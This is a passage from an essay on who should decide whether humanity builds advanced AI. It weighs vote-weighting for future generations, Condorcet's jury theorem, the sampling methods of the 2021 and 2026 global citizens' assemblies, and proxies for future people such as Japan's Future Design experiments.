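Another method is to cap future people's share of the vote. If they had a third of all votes and every guardian angel opposed building, supporters would need three-quarters of the votes of the living to win. In such cases the cap amounts to a supermajority rule, which is much easier to run than a system of guardian angels. In the example, all of the living gain from building, so they would still win by 24 billion votes to 12 billion. But future people would have the same share whether there were a billion of them or a trillion, so their share would no longer reflect their stakes. The cap makes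 more sense as a way to protect the living from becoming a permanent minority than as an estimate of what future people are owed.

Neither method avoids the repugnant conclusion. One could avoid it by counting how far each life is above or below some decent level, such as 10 units. The six trillion people with barely good lives would then count against AI rule. In the vote on building now, future people would still have 400 billion votes, since their lives are well above that level. But adding a thousand people at 5 units would count as a loss of 5,000, while adding a hundred people at −10 units, whose lives are worse than nothing, would count as a loss of only 2,000, so we would have to prefer creating the miserable people. Arrhenius (2009) argues in *Population ethics* that every existing theory has some consequence about this hard to accept.

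Tännsjö objects to such adjustments for another reason. If democracy is a method for adding up interests, rules that give some interests less weight bring in moral views from outside that method. He seems right that people would have to settle much of the moral question before counting the votes, and it isn't clear what purpose the votes would then serve.

### Democracy as a search for the right answer

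Tännsjö's alternative is what he calls the epistemic model of democracy, in which voters aim for the morally right answer instead of adding up interests. Only living people vote, and they vote for the option they think is right, even if another would be better for them. Future people don't need proxies because the voters are supposed to take their lives into account. In *Representing the Future* (Campos, 2020), André Santos Campos similarly holds that nobody can politically represent future people but that a democracy can still consider their interests.

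The main reason to expect voters to find the right answer is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when one of two options is correct and each voter independently has the same chance of choosing it. If that chance is above one half, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If each voter is right 51% of the time, for example, the majority is right about 74% of the time with 1,001 voters and about 98% of the time with 10,001.

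The theorem also works in reverse. If each of the 1,001 voters is right only 49% of the time, the majority is right about 26% of the time, and adding more voters makes things worse. This is a danger in decisions about AI because living voters have a personal interest in the outcome. Thompson thinks that people naturally prefer the near to the distant and that democracy amplifies this tendency. If most people overrated benefits they might see in their lifetimes, a worldwide vote could be less reliable than one person chosen at random. In US polls, most people wanted superhuman AI delayed, which gives some hope that they don't overrate those benefits, though they may simply fear for themselves.

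The assumption that voters' errors are independent is at least as doubtful. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* that a secret ballot stops voters from copying each other but does not make their errors independent, because they rely on much of the same evidence. Most people's views about extinction risk probably depend on a small number of experts and on what AI companies choose to disclose. If those sources are misleading, millions of people will err in the same direction.

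Dietrich and Spiekermann prefer a version of Condorcet's jury theorem that allows for voters sharing evidence. Larger groups are still more reliable, but only up to a limit, which depends on how often the shared evidence points the right way. If that evidence is right 70% of the time and misleading the other 30%, even eight billion voters will be right only about 70% of the time. Better evidence about what AI systems might do could then improve the decision more than another billion voters would.

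The epistemic model also assumes that there is a right answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that this doesn't require moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. A standard that a society had already worked out would be enough, as long as it didn't depend on the vote. But the voters would need to know which question they were answering. Someone who votes on whether building AI is good for people now alive may give a different answer from someone who votes on whether it is right overall, and we would learn little about either question by adding their votes together.

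Tännsjö's approach leaves voters to judge whether existing can be a benefit, whereas in Arrhenius's scheme the designer settles this in advance. Leaving the question to voters is a considerable advantage, because the answer determines whether there is a majority of 24 billion for building or one of 476 billion against. The best use of Arrhenius's arithmetic may be to show voters both results, with the assumptions behind them, and let them decide which is more convincing.

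If the aim of voting is only to get the right answer, the all-affected principle no longer explains who should vote, because an impartial expert with nothing at stake has a better claim to vote than a frightened parent. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a reply from the philosopher David Estlund, that nobody can identify the more competent people beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could rightly object to being ruled by them. This is a good reason not to let AI researchers decide alone, though it relies on what we owe the people left out as well as on what is most likely to be true.

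Tännsjö does not develop the epistemic model in detail, but he suggests in a footnote that 15 people picked at random could choose the founders who would write a constitution and decide who belongs to the electorate. Condorcet's theorem gives little support to a group this small if its members are barely better than chance. If each member had a 51% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 53% of the time. If hearing evidence raised each member's chance to 60%, and their mistakes remained independent, the majority would be right about 79% of the time, more often than a majority of 1,001 people at 51%.

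## Drawing a random sample to stand for humanity

If Condorcet's theorem applies here, a small group that hears good evidence can be more reliable than a much larger one that doesn't. But somebody has to choose the members. An AI company could pick people who already agreed with it, and a lottery in one country would leave out most of humanity. A worldwide civic lottery could avoid both problems. FIDE's guide *Organising a Democratic Lottery* says that everyone should have a fair chance of selection, the members should form a microcosm of the population, and outsiders should be able to check every step. These goals are harder to meet for the world than for a city because nobody has a list of everyone alive.

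### How the 2021 Global Assembly found its members

Civil society groups first tried a worldwide lottery in 2021. Their Global Assembly met online to discuss climate change and damage to nature, and presented its conclusions at COP26, that year's UN climate conference.

The organizers had no list of people to draw from, so they picked 100 points on a map at random, using a NASA database of population density, as Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* explains. Denser areas were more likely to get a point, so each person had roughly the same chance of living near one. They also capped the number of points per country and streamed the draw live. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) reports that the points fell in 49 countries. China and India got 18 each, the United States 5 and Indonesia 4.

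The organizers then looked for an organization near each point, such as a library, a sports club or a religious group, to act as a "community host". Each host had to find four to six possible members within 200 kilometers. The organizers wanted hosts to do this mainly by talking to people on the street and knocking on doors, since these methods also reach people who have no phone or formal address. The hosts found 675 candidates.

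According to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, the second lottery took place on September 27. A computer program picked one candidate from each point so that the group would match the world's population in gender, age, education and views on climate change. The match was close. For example, people aged 60 or over got 17 seats instead of the 18 proportional to their share of the population, and people who did not think climate change was a global crisis got 32 instead of 33. The largest gap was in education, where people who had studied until at least age 20 got 21 seats instead of 16.

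The members met for 68 hours between October 7 and December 18, in 20 sessions, mostly in groups of four to six people from nearby time zones. They spoke at least 13 languages, and 64% needed a translator. Each received $600, or about $8.80 an hour. Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly* counts 100 people at the start and 98 at the end, a very low dropout rate for such a demanding schedule. This was probably due in large part to the hosts, who supplied rooms, equipment and translation. The organizers' summary, Global Assembly (2022), which counts only 99 members, reports that the project raised $972,535 of its $1.2 million target. That is almost $10,000 per member, although some of it paid for local events and art projects.

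### How local hosts shaped the sample

At today's population of about 8.2 billion, 100 seats means one for every 82 million people. The hosts narrowed those 82 million to about seven candidates, and the second lottery chose one of the seven. Both lotteries were random, but most of the choosing happened between them, when each host decided whom to approach within a radius of 200 kilometers. A circle that size covers about 126,000 square kilometers, nearly the area of Greece.

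No one on Nicole Curato's team had helped to design the assembly or make its decisions, though Curato had chaired one of its advisory committees. The team was still frank about recruitment. The organizers' rules required at least two degrees of separation between hosts and members, so that hosts wouldn't simply invite their friends. But in interviews, some members said they knew their hosts from language courses or from working together in civil society groups, and others described their hosts as friends. Some hosts had invited relatives of people they knew.

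Many hosts had little choice. Lockdown rules during the Covid-19 pandemic often made it impossible to knock on doors. Some hosts were based far from the point on the map. Hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about a political event, and one in a Latin American city thought it was too dangerous to stop people on the street: "Maybe in Europe you can do it, but here, no." In close-knit communities, hosts could hardly avoid knowing the candidates.

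People who know the staff of a civil society group are probably more interested in public affairs than their neighbors, and more sympathetic to the organizers' aims. Matching the sample on age and education doesn't correct for this. It is hard to say how common the problem was, because Curato and colleagues interviewed only 48 people, including organizers and facilitators, and deliberately focused on disadvantaged members. But the pool clearly depended a great deal on whom the hosts knew.

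The hosts continued to have influence after the assembly began, because they provided or arranged most of the translation. A member from South Asia who understood Hindi noticed that a translator was attributing opinions to another member that the other member hadn't expressed. Other translators reduced long personal stories to one sentence. A member could therefore match what the sample required without the group ever hearing what she thought.

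### What chance does to 100 seats

Even a perfect lottery, with a complete list of people and no refusals, would sometimes produce an unrepresentative sample. If a group makes up a share *s* of humanity, the chance that a simple random draw of *n* people includes none of them is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. A draw of 100 people would have a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of humanity, roughly the population of Germany.

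None of the 100 points drawn at random in 2021 fell in Japan or Mexico, which each have more than 120 million people, but one fell in Singapore. A random draw of 100 misses a country that large about a fifth of the time, so this was not a fault in the draw. The draw also missed Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands, which Curato's team counts among the places climate change affects most.

A random sample can also, by chance, have a different majority from the population. Pollsters describe this risk with a margin of error. A random sample's result will fall within that margin of the true figure 95% of the time. When opinion is evenly divided, the margin is about 98/√*n* percentage points. The table compares 100 members with 1,000, the number the 2021 organizers hoped to reach in future.

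| Simple random draw | 100 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of selection | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 8.2 million |
| Chance that a group with 1% of humanity has no member | 37% | 0.004% |
| Chance that a country of 10 million has no member | 88.5% | 30% |
| Margin of error | 9.8 points | 3.1 points |

Suppose that 55% of humanity opposed a dangerous training run and the rest favored it. In a random sample of 100 people, a majority would favor the run about 13% of the time, and the sample would be tied another 5% of the time. In a sample of 1,000, a majority would favor it less than once in a thousand draws.

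Small countries could easily have no members in either case. To have a 95% chance of including at least one person from a particular country of 10 million, the organizers would need about 2,450 members.

The Global Citizens' Assembly is the group behind a second worldwide assembly in 2026. Its *Global assemblies* defends having only about 100 members by arguing that a smaller group has better conversations. This isn't very convincing, since the members in 2021 mostly talked in groups of four to six, and 1,000 people could do the same. However, combining the conclusions of 200 small groups would be harder than combining those of 20, and at the 2021 cost per seat, 1,000 members would cost nearly $10 million.

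### What quotas repair

Matching the sample to the population with quotas removes some of the chance variation. In a simple random draw of 100 adults, the number aged 60 or over would usually fall between 11 and 26, but a quota can hold it at about 18. This would be worth doing in a consultation on AI because older and younger people may have opposite interests in delaying AI, so a chance imbalance in age could change the result.

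Quotas make a sample more accurate only to the extent that the traits they balance predict people's views. If age, gender and education together explained 10% of the variation in what people think about AI, quotas on all three would cut the margin of error for a sample of 100 from 9.8 points to about 9.3. Most of the disagreement would be among people of the same age, gender and education, and chance would still determine which of them were drawn.

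Quotas can also conflict with giving everyone an equal chance. Suppose only 100 of the 675 candidates had little or no schooling, but the quota reserved 32 of the seats for them. Each would have a 32% chance of selection, compared with about 12% for everyone else. This seems acceptable when hosts have missed people with little schooling, since the quota makes up for some of the bias in the pool. But the final lottery is then fair only to the groups the organizers chose to count, not to each candidate.

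The lottery excluded most of the world's children because the age targets in 2021 covered people aged 15 and over, with a minimum age that varied by country.

### People who refuse and places that are unsafe

When someone refuses to take part, organizers using quotas replace them with a willing person who has the same recorded traits. If a 70-year-old woman declines because she distrusts international organizations, her seat will probably go to a 70-year-old woman who trusts them.

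Unequal acceptance rates could badly distort a consultation on AI. Suppose half of humanity wants AI companies to press ahead and half wants them to stop, but 10% of the first group would accept an invitation and only 5% of the second. Two-thirds of those who accepted would want the companies to press ahead. Inviting more people wouldn't correct this. An assembly of 1,000 would have a margin of error of about 3 points, but its results would center on about 67% instead of 50%.

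Organizers can try to prevent this by setting a quota for opinions. In 2021, they asked candidates whether climate change was a global crisis and matched the mix of answers to a UN survey. Hosts looked for four people who thought it was an emergency and two who didn't, and some struggled to find the two. Nearly a third of the members had answered no, but Curato's team reports that climate denial did not feature in their discussions. Arguments against economic growth or capitalism, which are common among activists, were also largely missing.

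The question may have been a poor test, because many members felt they hadn't known enough about climate change to give a meaningful answer. A "no" didn't necessarily mean that they rejected the science. The choice of expert evidence may also have discouraged some arguments, and members were reluctant to offend one another. One member from Southeast Asia wanted to complain about a Chinese-owned coal plant but kept quiet because the group included a Chinese member.

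A similar question about AI could fail in the same way. Someone in a village without reliable electricity may have no opinion about superintelligence when a host asks, and organizers would also need a reliable world survey to match the answers to. *How to Constitute Global Citizens' Forums* compares random selection with alternatives such as choosing people for the range of arguments they would bring, and suggests combining methods. That would help to include rare views, but somebody would have to decide which arguments to include, and an AI company and its critics would probably choose very different ones.

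Quotas don't solve the problem of recruiting in unsafe places either. A quota can reserve a seat for a country at war, but a host there may still be unable to knock on doors and have to rely more on personal contacts. The organizers did fill seats in Syria, Yemen and Myanmar, but that doesn't show how freely the hosts could recruit.

Taking part was also harder in such places. One member in a conflict zone in central Africa asked a translator to come to their home because traveling would have broken the curfew. A woman in South America rode 12 kilometers by motorbike to reach her host, then rode back in time for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Everyone received the same $600, but some had to spend it on equipment or a secure place to meet.

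Fear would probably matter more in a consultation on AI than it did in 2021. China would be due about 17 of every 100 seats, and members from there might have to say whether their own government should stop a major AI program. Organizers could hide members' names from the public, but the hosts would still know who they were.

### What changed in 2026

The 105 members of the second worldwide assembly met online from January 17 to March 14, 2026, to discuss food and climate change. Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* describes the selection method, which again began with points on NASA's population map and relied on local hosts.

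| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 (98 finished) | 105 |
| Countries | 49 | At least 60 |
| Candidates each host had to find | 4 to 6 | 5 to 10 |
| Adjustments to the map lottery | Cap per country | Caps per country and UN region, a minimum of 60 countries, slightly more weight for climate-vulnerable places |
| Time together | 68 hours in 20 sessions | 42 hours in 14 sessions |

The most important change was in how the organizers treated countries. The first lottery drew 100 points and reached only 49 countries, so reaching 60 with 105 points probably required favoring smaller countries somewhat. The organizers now promise a "near-equal" chance of selection. This is a reasonable compromise when the aim is to hear from more kinds of places, but it departs from the principle that every living person should have the same chance.

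The extra weight for climate-vulnerable countries follows a suggestion in the 2021 evaluation, which distinguishes between including everyone a decision affects and giving the most say to those it affects most deeply. Extinction gives no reason to weight some countries more heavily, because it would kill people in every country. If people survived under AI rule, some countries might fare much worse than others, but nobody knows which, so there would be little basis for choosing the weights.

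Hosts still controlled who entered the pool, although the final lottery drew from more candidates. Anna Mbabazi, a farmer in Uganda, was invited by phone to apply rather than through a chance meeting, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *Anna's story*. *Global assemblies* lists the traits as age, gender, geography, income, education and lived experience. It does not list views on climate change, which had their own quota in 2021.

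The schedule was cut from 68 hours to 42, although the organizers of the first assembly had concluded that it needed more time for deliberation. Some members in 2021 gave up sleep or paid work to attend, and people with several jobs may be more willing to join a shorter assembly. But members also have less time to question what experts tell them. This was already a weakness in 2021, when some members treated the sessions as a class and the facilitators as teachers.

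In Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026), Rich Wilson, one of the organizers, reports that every recommendation got at least 85% support. Support for one contested proposal, about forests and industrial animal farming, shifted by 29 percentage points during the assembly. Wilson takes this as proof that people given time and evidence will reach such conclusions on their own. He may be right, but the same result could come from a sample that was already sympathetic or from members too polite to hold out, and we can't tell from the votes alone which explanation is correct.

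### Whether an equal chance of selection is a say

Suppose organizers solved all these problems and drew 100 names from a perfect list of everyone alive. The nurse in Manila who opposes a dangerous training run would have a 1 in 82 million chance of selection and, if selected, one of the assembly's 100 votes. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 8.2 billion, which is her share of the votes in a world election. Before the draw, a lottery gives everyone the same expected influence as an equal vote.

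A random draw can give everyone an equal chance of a say, but only the people drawn get one. If a hundred people are drawn, each has a hundredth of the votes and everybody else has none. Similarly, a lottery is a fair way to decide who gets a medicine when a hospital has too few doses, but the people who lose are still untreated.

Eight billion people can't all get a say by taking turns, as citizens could in ancient Athens. Lotteries filled most public offices there, and a citizen could reasonably expect to hold one at some point. For each person in the world to have an even chance of serving at least once in 60 years, a world assembly would need about 95 million new members every year. Taking turns also makes little sense for a decision that humanity might make only once, such as whether to build superintelligence.

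The philosopher Cristina Lafont gives the best-known argument against letting such assemblies decide. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that this would require everyone else to show "blind deference" to the members. People who defer to an elected politician have some control because they can vote the politician out, but they have no such control over members picked by lottery, who never need their support.

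Defenders of lotteries often reply that the members are people like us. Lafont answers that they resemble the public only at the start. They then spend weeks hearing evidence, which is the purpose of the assembly, and come to think differently from people who haven't heard it. This happened in both worldwide assemblies. The share of members who were "very interested" in the climate and ecological crisis rose from 53% to 69% in 2021, and the 29-point shift on forests and farming came in 2026. The members' approval adds little if they end up agreeing with the public, and if they disagree, the public has to accept a conclusion that nobody has persuaded it of.

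The members also disagree among themselves, so resemblance is a poor reason to accept the majority's view. The nurse can't tell whether someone with her values would have been in the majority or the minority. The Philippines had two members in 2021, and even if both had voted to allow the training run, she might have voted against it after hearing the same evidence.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who defends a large role for randomly selected assemblies in *Open Democracy* (2020), thinks some deference is unavoidable because no large society can have everyone deliberate about everything, so a few people always decide for the rest. Elections tend to choose people who are rich, confident or well known, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance of being chosen. Landemore also wants assemblies to work in public and citizens to have ways to start or challenge proposals, which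 would make deference less blind. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero adds that voters usually know too little about what politicians do to hold them to account, so elections give people less control than Lafont's comparison suggests.

These replies weaken the contrast with elections, but they don't give the nurse any influence. A voter who knows little about a politician can still help to remove one who causes an obvious disaster, but nobody can remove an assembly that met once, made its decision and disbanded.

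Warren and the political scientist John Gastil gave a different reply in 2015, arguing that people can have good reasons to trust an assembly without studying the issue themselves. Its members have no careers to protect, and outsiders can check whether they heard more than one side. In 2004 a citizens' assembly in British Columbia proposed a new voting system, and nearly 58% of voters supported it in a referendum the next year, just short of the 60% it needed. Many supporters knew little about the system but trusted the people who had recommended it, and this trust wasn't blind because they could still vote no.

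But people can't have good reasons to trust an assembly they have never heard of. UNA-UK reports that 70% of French people knew about their country's climate convention. By contrast, in *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, Mellier and Wilson (2023) say that the assembly they helped to organize in 2021 had a relatively low media profile. If an assembly of 100 strangers approved a dangerous training run, a farmer in Peru who had never heard of the assembly would have no more reason to accept the decision than if a company's board had made it.

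Perhaps the best reply to Lafont is to compare a random sample with the present arrangement. In a foreword to the 2021 evaluation, the political theorist John Dryzek suggests judging a global assembly against the other ways citizens can take part in global decisions, all of which have serious faults. Nearly all of humanity already has to defer on AI to people it can neither choose nor remove. A random sample would at least be less likely to share the companies' interest in going ahead, so it seems better if those are the only two options.

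They aren't the only options, and Lafont does not oppose assemblies as such. An assembly can publish its conclusions and reasons to start a wider debate, for example by showing that its members, after studying a risk that most of the public accepts, rejected it. Nobody has to defer to the assembly. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring worldwide citizen deliberation into AI governance, could pursue this more modest role without claiming that the members decide for everyone. But then the people who weren't selected would need another way to have their say.

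Giving everyone an equal chance of selection is a fair way to fill an assembly that can't seat everybody. A nurse has the same claim to a seat as the chief executive of an AI company, and few institutions treat them so equally. If she isn't selected, she will have a say only if the assembly answers her objections or she can vote on its proposals.

A lottery can select only people who exist, so people not yet born have no chance of being drawn. The facilitators in 2021 tried to bring them to mind in the first session by asking members to place seven generations of their family on a timeline, from great-grandparents to great-grandchildren, and to describe their hopes for the youngest. This may well have made the members think harder about the future. But the hopes were the members' own, and their great-grandchildren might want something else.

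## Appointing someone to speak for future generations

Many theorists want to appoint someone to speak for future people, who can't correct what others write about their hopes. A proxy is a person or office that speaks or votes for people who cannot take part. Familiar examples include a parent who picks a child's school and a relative who decides on treatment for someone in a coma. Somebody can usually check what these proxies do. The child grows up and may complain, the patient may wake up, and a court can remove a guardian who steals.

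People born in 2150 can't choose a proxy in 2026, tell that person what to ask for, or dismiss them for asking for the wrong thing. Unlike the perfect proxies in Arrhenius's scheme, a real proxy would also have opinions, friends and a career that could influence their decisions.

### Speaking for people who cannot object

Voters are partly responsible for what their parliament does, because they chose its members and can vote them out. As González-Ricoy explains on the Blog of the APA, future people can neither choose nor remove a commissioner who claims to represent them. They also won't all want the same things. One generation may care more about the climate and another about public debt, and people within each generation will disagree.

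Some theorists answer that people can have a representative they didn't choose. On one view, it is enough that a court or an international organization accepts someone as speaking for future generations. Others think a representative only needs to share the interests of the people represented, as the young may share the interests of the unborn. Still others suggest that an independent expert can represent future people by doing what those people would do in the same circumstances.

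These replies don't help much when people disagree about what future generations need. A court can let someone speak for them who is wrong about what they need. The philosopher Anja Karnein worries that proxies may use their role to pursue their own aims, since nobody from the future can contradict them. Even sincere proxies may disagree. An AI company could find a philosopher who sincerely believes that future people would want it to hurry, and its critics could find one who sincerely believes the opposite.

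In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, Byskov and Hyams propose that a proxy is legitimate if we can reasonably expect that future people would approve of it if they could. They compare this with a relative who consents to surgery for an unconscious patient and has to consider what the patient would have wanted. Since almost anyone could claim to pass this test, they also require the proxy to have lived through something like what future people will face and to be motivated to help them. Motivation is easy to fake, so they look mainly for experience, citing psychological research in which similar experiences often produced empathy and empathy made people more willing to help. They conclude that people already suffering from climate change should speak for future generations on climate policy.

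This proposal is sensible for floods and heat waves but hard to apply to AI, because nobody has lived under permanent AI rule. The closest candidates might be people who grew up under a dictatorship they couldn't remove, or welfare claimants whom a faulty algorithm picked out for investigation. They could tell an assembly what it is like to be unable to contest a decision about one's own life, but nobody has any comparable experience of human extinction.

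Another response is to give the proxy less to guess about. In *Why and How Should We Represent Future Generations in Policy Making?*, Beyleveld, Düwell and Spahn point out that we don't know whether people who grow up in cities will still value wilderness. They propose that proxies protect basic rights instead of preferences. Following the philosopher Alan Gewirth, they base these rights on what anyone needs to pursue any goal. These needs include life, health, food, freedom of action and accurate information. Future people would have these rights whoever they turned out to be, so Beyleveld and colleagues think this approach also avoids the non-identity problem.

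A proxy with this brief could object to permanent AI rule without predicting tastes in 2150, because losing freedom of action would violate a basic right. But the list also includes health, so a proxy who thought AI would end most disease could cite the same list in favor of building it. The list alone doesn't determine how much risk to freedom a given gain in health would justify.

### Seats in parliament

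The legislature is an obvious place for a proxy. In 1983 the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren argued for giving future generations representatives in legislatures. The difficulty is deciding who should elect them.

In 1996 the political theorist Andrew Dobson suggested a substitute electorate, drawn from groups committed to environmental sustainability, whose members would vote once as ordinary citizens and once on behalf of future generations. The philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli objected that these groups don't care about everything that matters to future people, and proposed giving every citizen the second vote. Citizens would use it to choose special representatives from government-approved parties devoted to future generations. These representatives could delay laws but not block them permanently.

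Thompson criticizes both plans for trying to make the new representatives resemble ordinary ones. Dobson's plan would give some citizens two votes and the rest one, while Ekeli's would let the government restrict who can stand for election. Such proposals also tend to include an arbitrary number of seats, typically two, because nobody knows how many future people there will be. Two members would rarely change the result of a vote in a parliament of 600.

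Both plans would quickly go wrong on AI. If AI safety groups formed the substitute electorate, they would probably choose representatives who wanted delay, and AI enthusiasts would reply that they care about the future too. Under Ekeli's plan, a government racing to build advanced AI could rule that parties opposed to the race weren't genuinely devoted to posterity.

Reserving seats for young people avoids some of this. The philosopher Juliana Bidadanure has examined whether youth quotas could also serve future generations. Young representatives belong to a group that exists and can object to what they say, and on average they will live with the results for longer than older representatives will. But a 20-year-old in 2026 may want medical advances to come soon enough to benefit from them, while someone born in 2150 has no reason to want them that soon. Youth seats are therefore easier to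 defend as a way to represent young people than as a way to represent future generations.

### Trustees who protect the power to decide

Thompson accepts that these representatives can't have constituents and proposes a narrower job for them. They would be trustees of the democratic process, responsible for making sure that future citizens can still govern themselves. They wouldn't have to know whether those citizens will want national parks or proportional representation.

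The less demanding version of this duty borrows from John Locke, who thought people could take land if they left "enough, and as good" for others. It requires each generation to leave the next at least as much capacity to make collective decisions as it has. The more demanding version requires each generation to increase that capacity until doing so would begin to reduce its own control.

Thompson models the trustees on the tribunes of the Roman Republic, who protected ordinary citizens, could veto laws, and answered to nobody else while in office. A modern version might be a commission of experts or a citizens' assembly. Thompson considers the assembly more legitimate because its members at least resemble the ordinary citizens of the future. The trustees could require governments to publish a "posterity impact statement" defending any decision that weakens future citizens' control. They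 could also temporarily halt such a decision, though an independent court would have to review their challenge.

Permanent AI rule is almost exactly what such trustees should prevent, even if people were comfortable under it. The mandate also suits decisions that humanity can't reverse. The next generation can still start a training run that a trustee wrongly delayed, but it may have no choice if the trustee wrongly allowed the run.

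The mandate is less useful against extinction, because Thompson assumes that future citizens will have a democratic state to belong to. If there are no future citizens, nobody is left with less power than we have, so on a careless reading, extinction would not breach the Lockean duty. Trustees could protect everyone alive on other grounds, but they would need a further reason to protect the existence of later generations.

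### Assemblies, assessments and an upper house

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), the philosophers John and MacAskill propose four institutions. They start from longtermism, the view that the interests of the vast number of people who may live later matter enormously. Three of the institutions are modest enough to try now: government research institutes, permanent citizens' assemblies for the future, and impact assessments. The fourth, an upper house of parliament, is a longer-term hope.

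The "futures assembly" would give advice on behalf of future generations. Its 50 to 250 members would be chosen by lottery, serve for roughly two years, and be paid about as much as legislators. They would have far more time to learn than members of the 2021 Global Assembly had, and they wouldn't have to seek reelection. The proposal predicts that ignoring their advice would damage a government's reputation, which seems optimistic if most voters hadn't heard of it.

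For impact assessments, John and MacAskill cite a UK bill from John Bird, a campaigner and member of the House of Lords. It would have required public bodies to publish how their proposals would affect people at least 25 years ahead, or to explain why they didn't need to. John and MacAskill want assessments with no time limit and no discount for later effects. Neither version would automatically apply to private companies, which make most decisions to train advanced AI.

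The upper house would represent future generations, and the lower house would represent the living. Members of the upper house would be picked by lottery, perhaps with some experts added. Both houses would have to pass every law, so the upper house could veto any bill. But that veto might not protect future generations from AI, because a company doesn't usually need a new law before it trains a larger model. The upper house could block a bill to limit training more easily than it could stop the training, and the lower house could reject any bill the upper house wrote.

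The proposal also includes a clever way to keep members honest. Decades later, the upper house of the day would set their pensions according to how well their decisions had turned out, knowing that a later house would judge it in the same way. This gives people in the future some power over their representatives in the present, which critics say is missing. But it fails in the cases that matter here. After an extinction there would be no house to cut pensions, and under permanent AI rule the body that set them might answer to the AI systems.

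### Asking living people to play future ones

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo instead had some members of the public play the part of future people and negotiate with the rest. In *Future Design* (Saijo, 2019), he recalls first calling this group a "Ministry of the Future". A colleague told him that the Iroquois had long considered decisions from the point of view of the seventh generation to come. Saijo's movement, also called Future Design, has run experiments, which are rare in this field.

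In the best-known experiment, *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) put students at Kochi University of Technology in groups of three. Each group stood for a generation and had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money to share. In the first generation, option A paid 3,600 yen and option B paid 2,700. Choosing A cut both options by 900 yen for every later group, while choosing B left them unchanged. The instructions used neutral words and didn't mention generations.

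In some groups, the experimenters asked one member to negotiate on behalf of later groups. This member still received a share of whatever the current group chose, so the job brought no financial reward. The table shows how many groups chose the sustainable option, B. "Prosocial" members are those whose questionnaire answers showed that they tended to share fairly.

| Groups choosing the sustainable option | Without a proxy | With a proxy |
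|---|---|---|
| All groups | 7 of 25 (28%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| First group in each chain | 1 of 5 | 5 of 7 |
| All three members prosocial | 7 of 16 | 8 of 14 |
| At least one member not prosocial | 0 of 9 | 13 of 21 |

The proxy made a large difference except where everyone was already inclined to share. Having one also seems to have changed other people's minds. Among members with no special role, 54% ended up favoring B when a proxy was present, compared with 28% in groups without one. Discussions with a proxy averaged almost six minutes, compared with three and a half without one. But about 30% of the proxies ended up favoring A, the option that hurt the people they were supposed to speak for.

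The 60 groups provide less evidence than 60 independent groups would, because they belonged to only 12 chains and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. The first group in each chain had no predecessors to copy. These groups show the same pattern, but there were only 12 of them. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what professors seemed to want, and that one proxy in a group of three may have more influence than one in a larger group.

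More recently, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, tested role-play in a 2021 survey of 950 people in Taiwan. A randomly chosen half imagined taking a time machine to 2050 and wrote down what they found there. They were then told that they now represented future generations and asked to compare climate policies. This group was 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than the others to choose a carbon tax over no tax, even when the tax would reduce economic output.

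The control group skipped the exercise, so the result doesn't separate the effect of speaking for future people from the effect of spending a few minutes thinking about the climate. Only the first group got a reminder that today's emissions affect the future. Nobody had to pay the tax they chose. Kuo and colleagues also mention less encouraging results from other studies. In one, in Bangladesh, role-play worked in rural areas but had little effect in cities. In another, it didn't make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

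Conformity may explain some of the effect in group discussions. Japan SPOTLIGHT describes an experiment in which support for one of two policies reached 87.7% in groups with an imaginary future member. Many of those who changed their minds moved toward the majority, perhaps because of peer pressure. If so, a proxy who was wrong might be just as persuasive.

In the Kochi experiment, the proxy also didn't have to work out what later groups wanted, which is the hardest part of the job. Everyone knew that those groups existed, because the students had seen each other in the waiting room, and that they would want more money. So the experiment shows that a proxy can make people care more about a known interest, but not whether a proxy can work out what people want when nobody knows, which is the problem with AI.

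### What happened in Yahaba

Yahaba, a town of about 28,000 people in northern Japan, was the first to use Future Design in real decisions. In 2015 around 20 residents, aged from their twenties to their eighties, met five times over six months. According to RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, they worked in four groups, two of which spoke as people living in 2060.

The people speaking for the present wanted to attract companies to create jobs. The "residents of 2060" wanted companies that would help the town process its own farm produce and become known for health. One group wanted to turn a local mountain into a nature park in honor of the writer Kenji Miyazawa, who had set a famous story there. With so few people, though, a couple of imaginative members could account for much of the difference between the groups.

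Yahaba is best known for persuading residents to accept higher water charges. The Future Design Research Center presents this as a success for its method, because residents who had taken part in Future Design proposed the increase, which then went ahead. But according to Atsuko Ichioka's longer Japanese case study (2026), volunteers had been meeting about once a month since 2008 to learn how the water system worked, and they first proposed raising the charges in 2011, four years before anyone played a resident of 2060. They proposed it again after the role-play, and the town, its council and residents agreed on the increase in 2018. The role-play may have helped, but several years of learning about old pipes had already persuaded the volunteers.

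In 2019 the town used the method for its general plan. This time 25 volunteers met six times and made 110 proposals, of which 55 entered the plan. One concerned a declining hot-spring resort that some people expected the town to scale back or close. The volunteers decided that future residents would need it, and the plan now promotes the whole area around it. They may well be right, but residents who have to pay for repairs in 2060 might disagree.

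Ichioka also reports that participants now all take the future role together instead of splitting into opposing sides. In Yahaba's 2019 workshops, participants first discussed what they wanted now, because people who arrive with complaints need to voice them before they can imagine being somebody else. An assembly on AI could easily use this approach, which would make its members consider later generations without giving any member the authority to say what those generations want.

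### What national offices have managed to do

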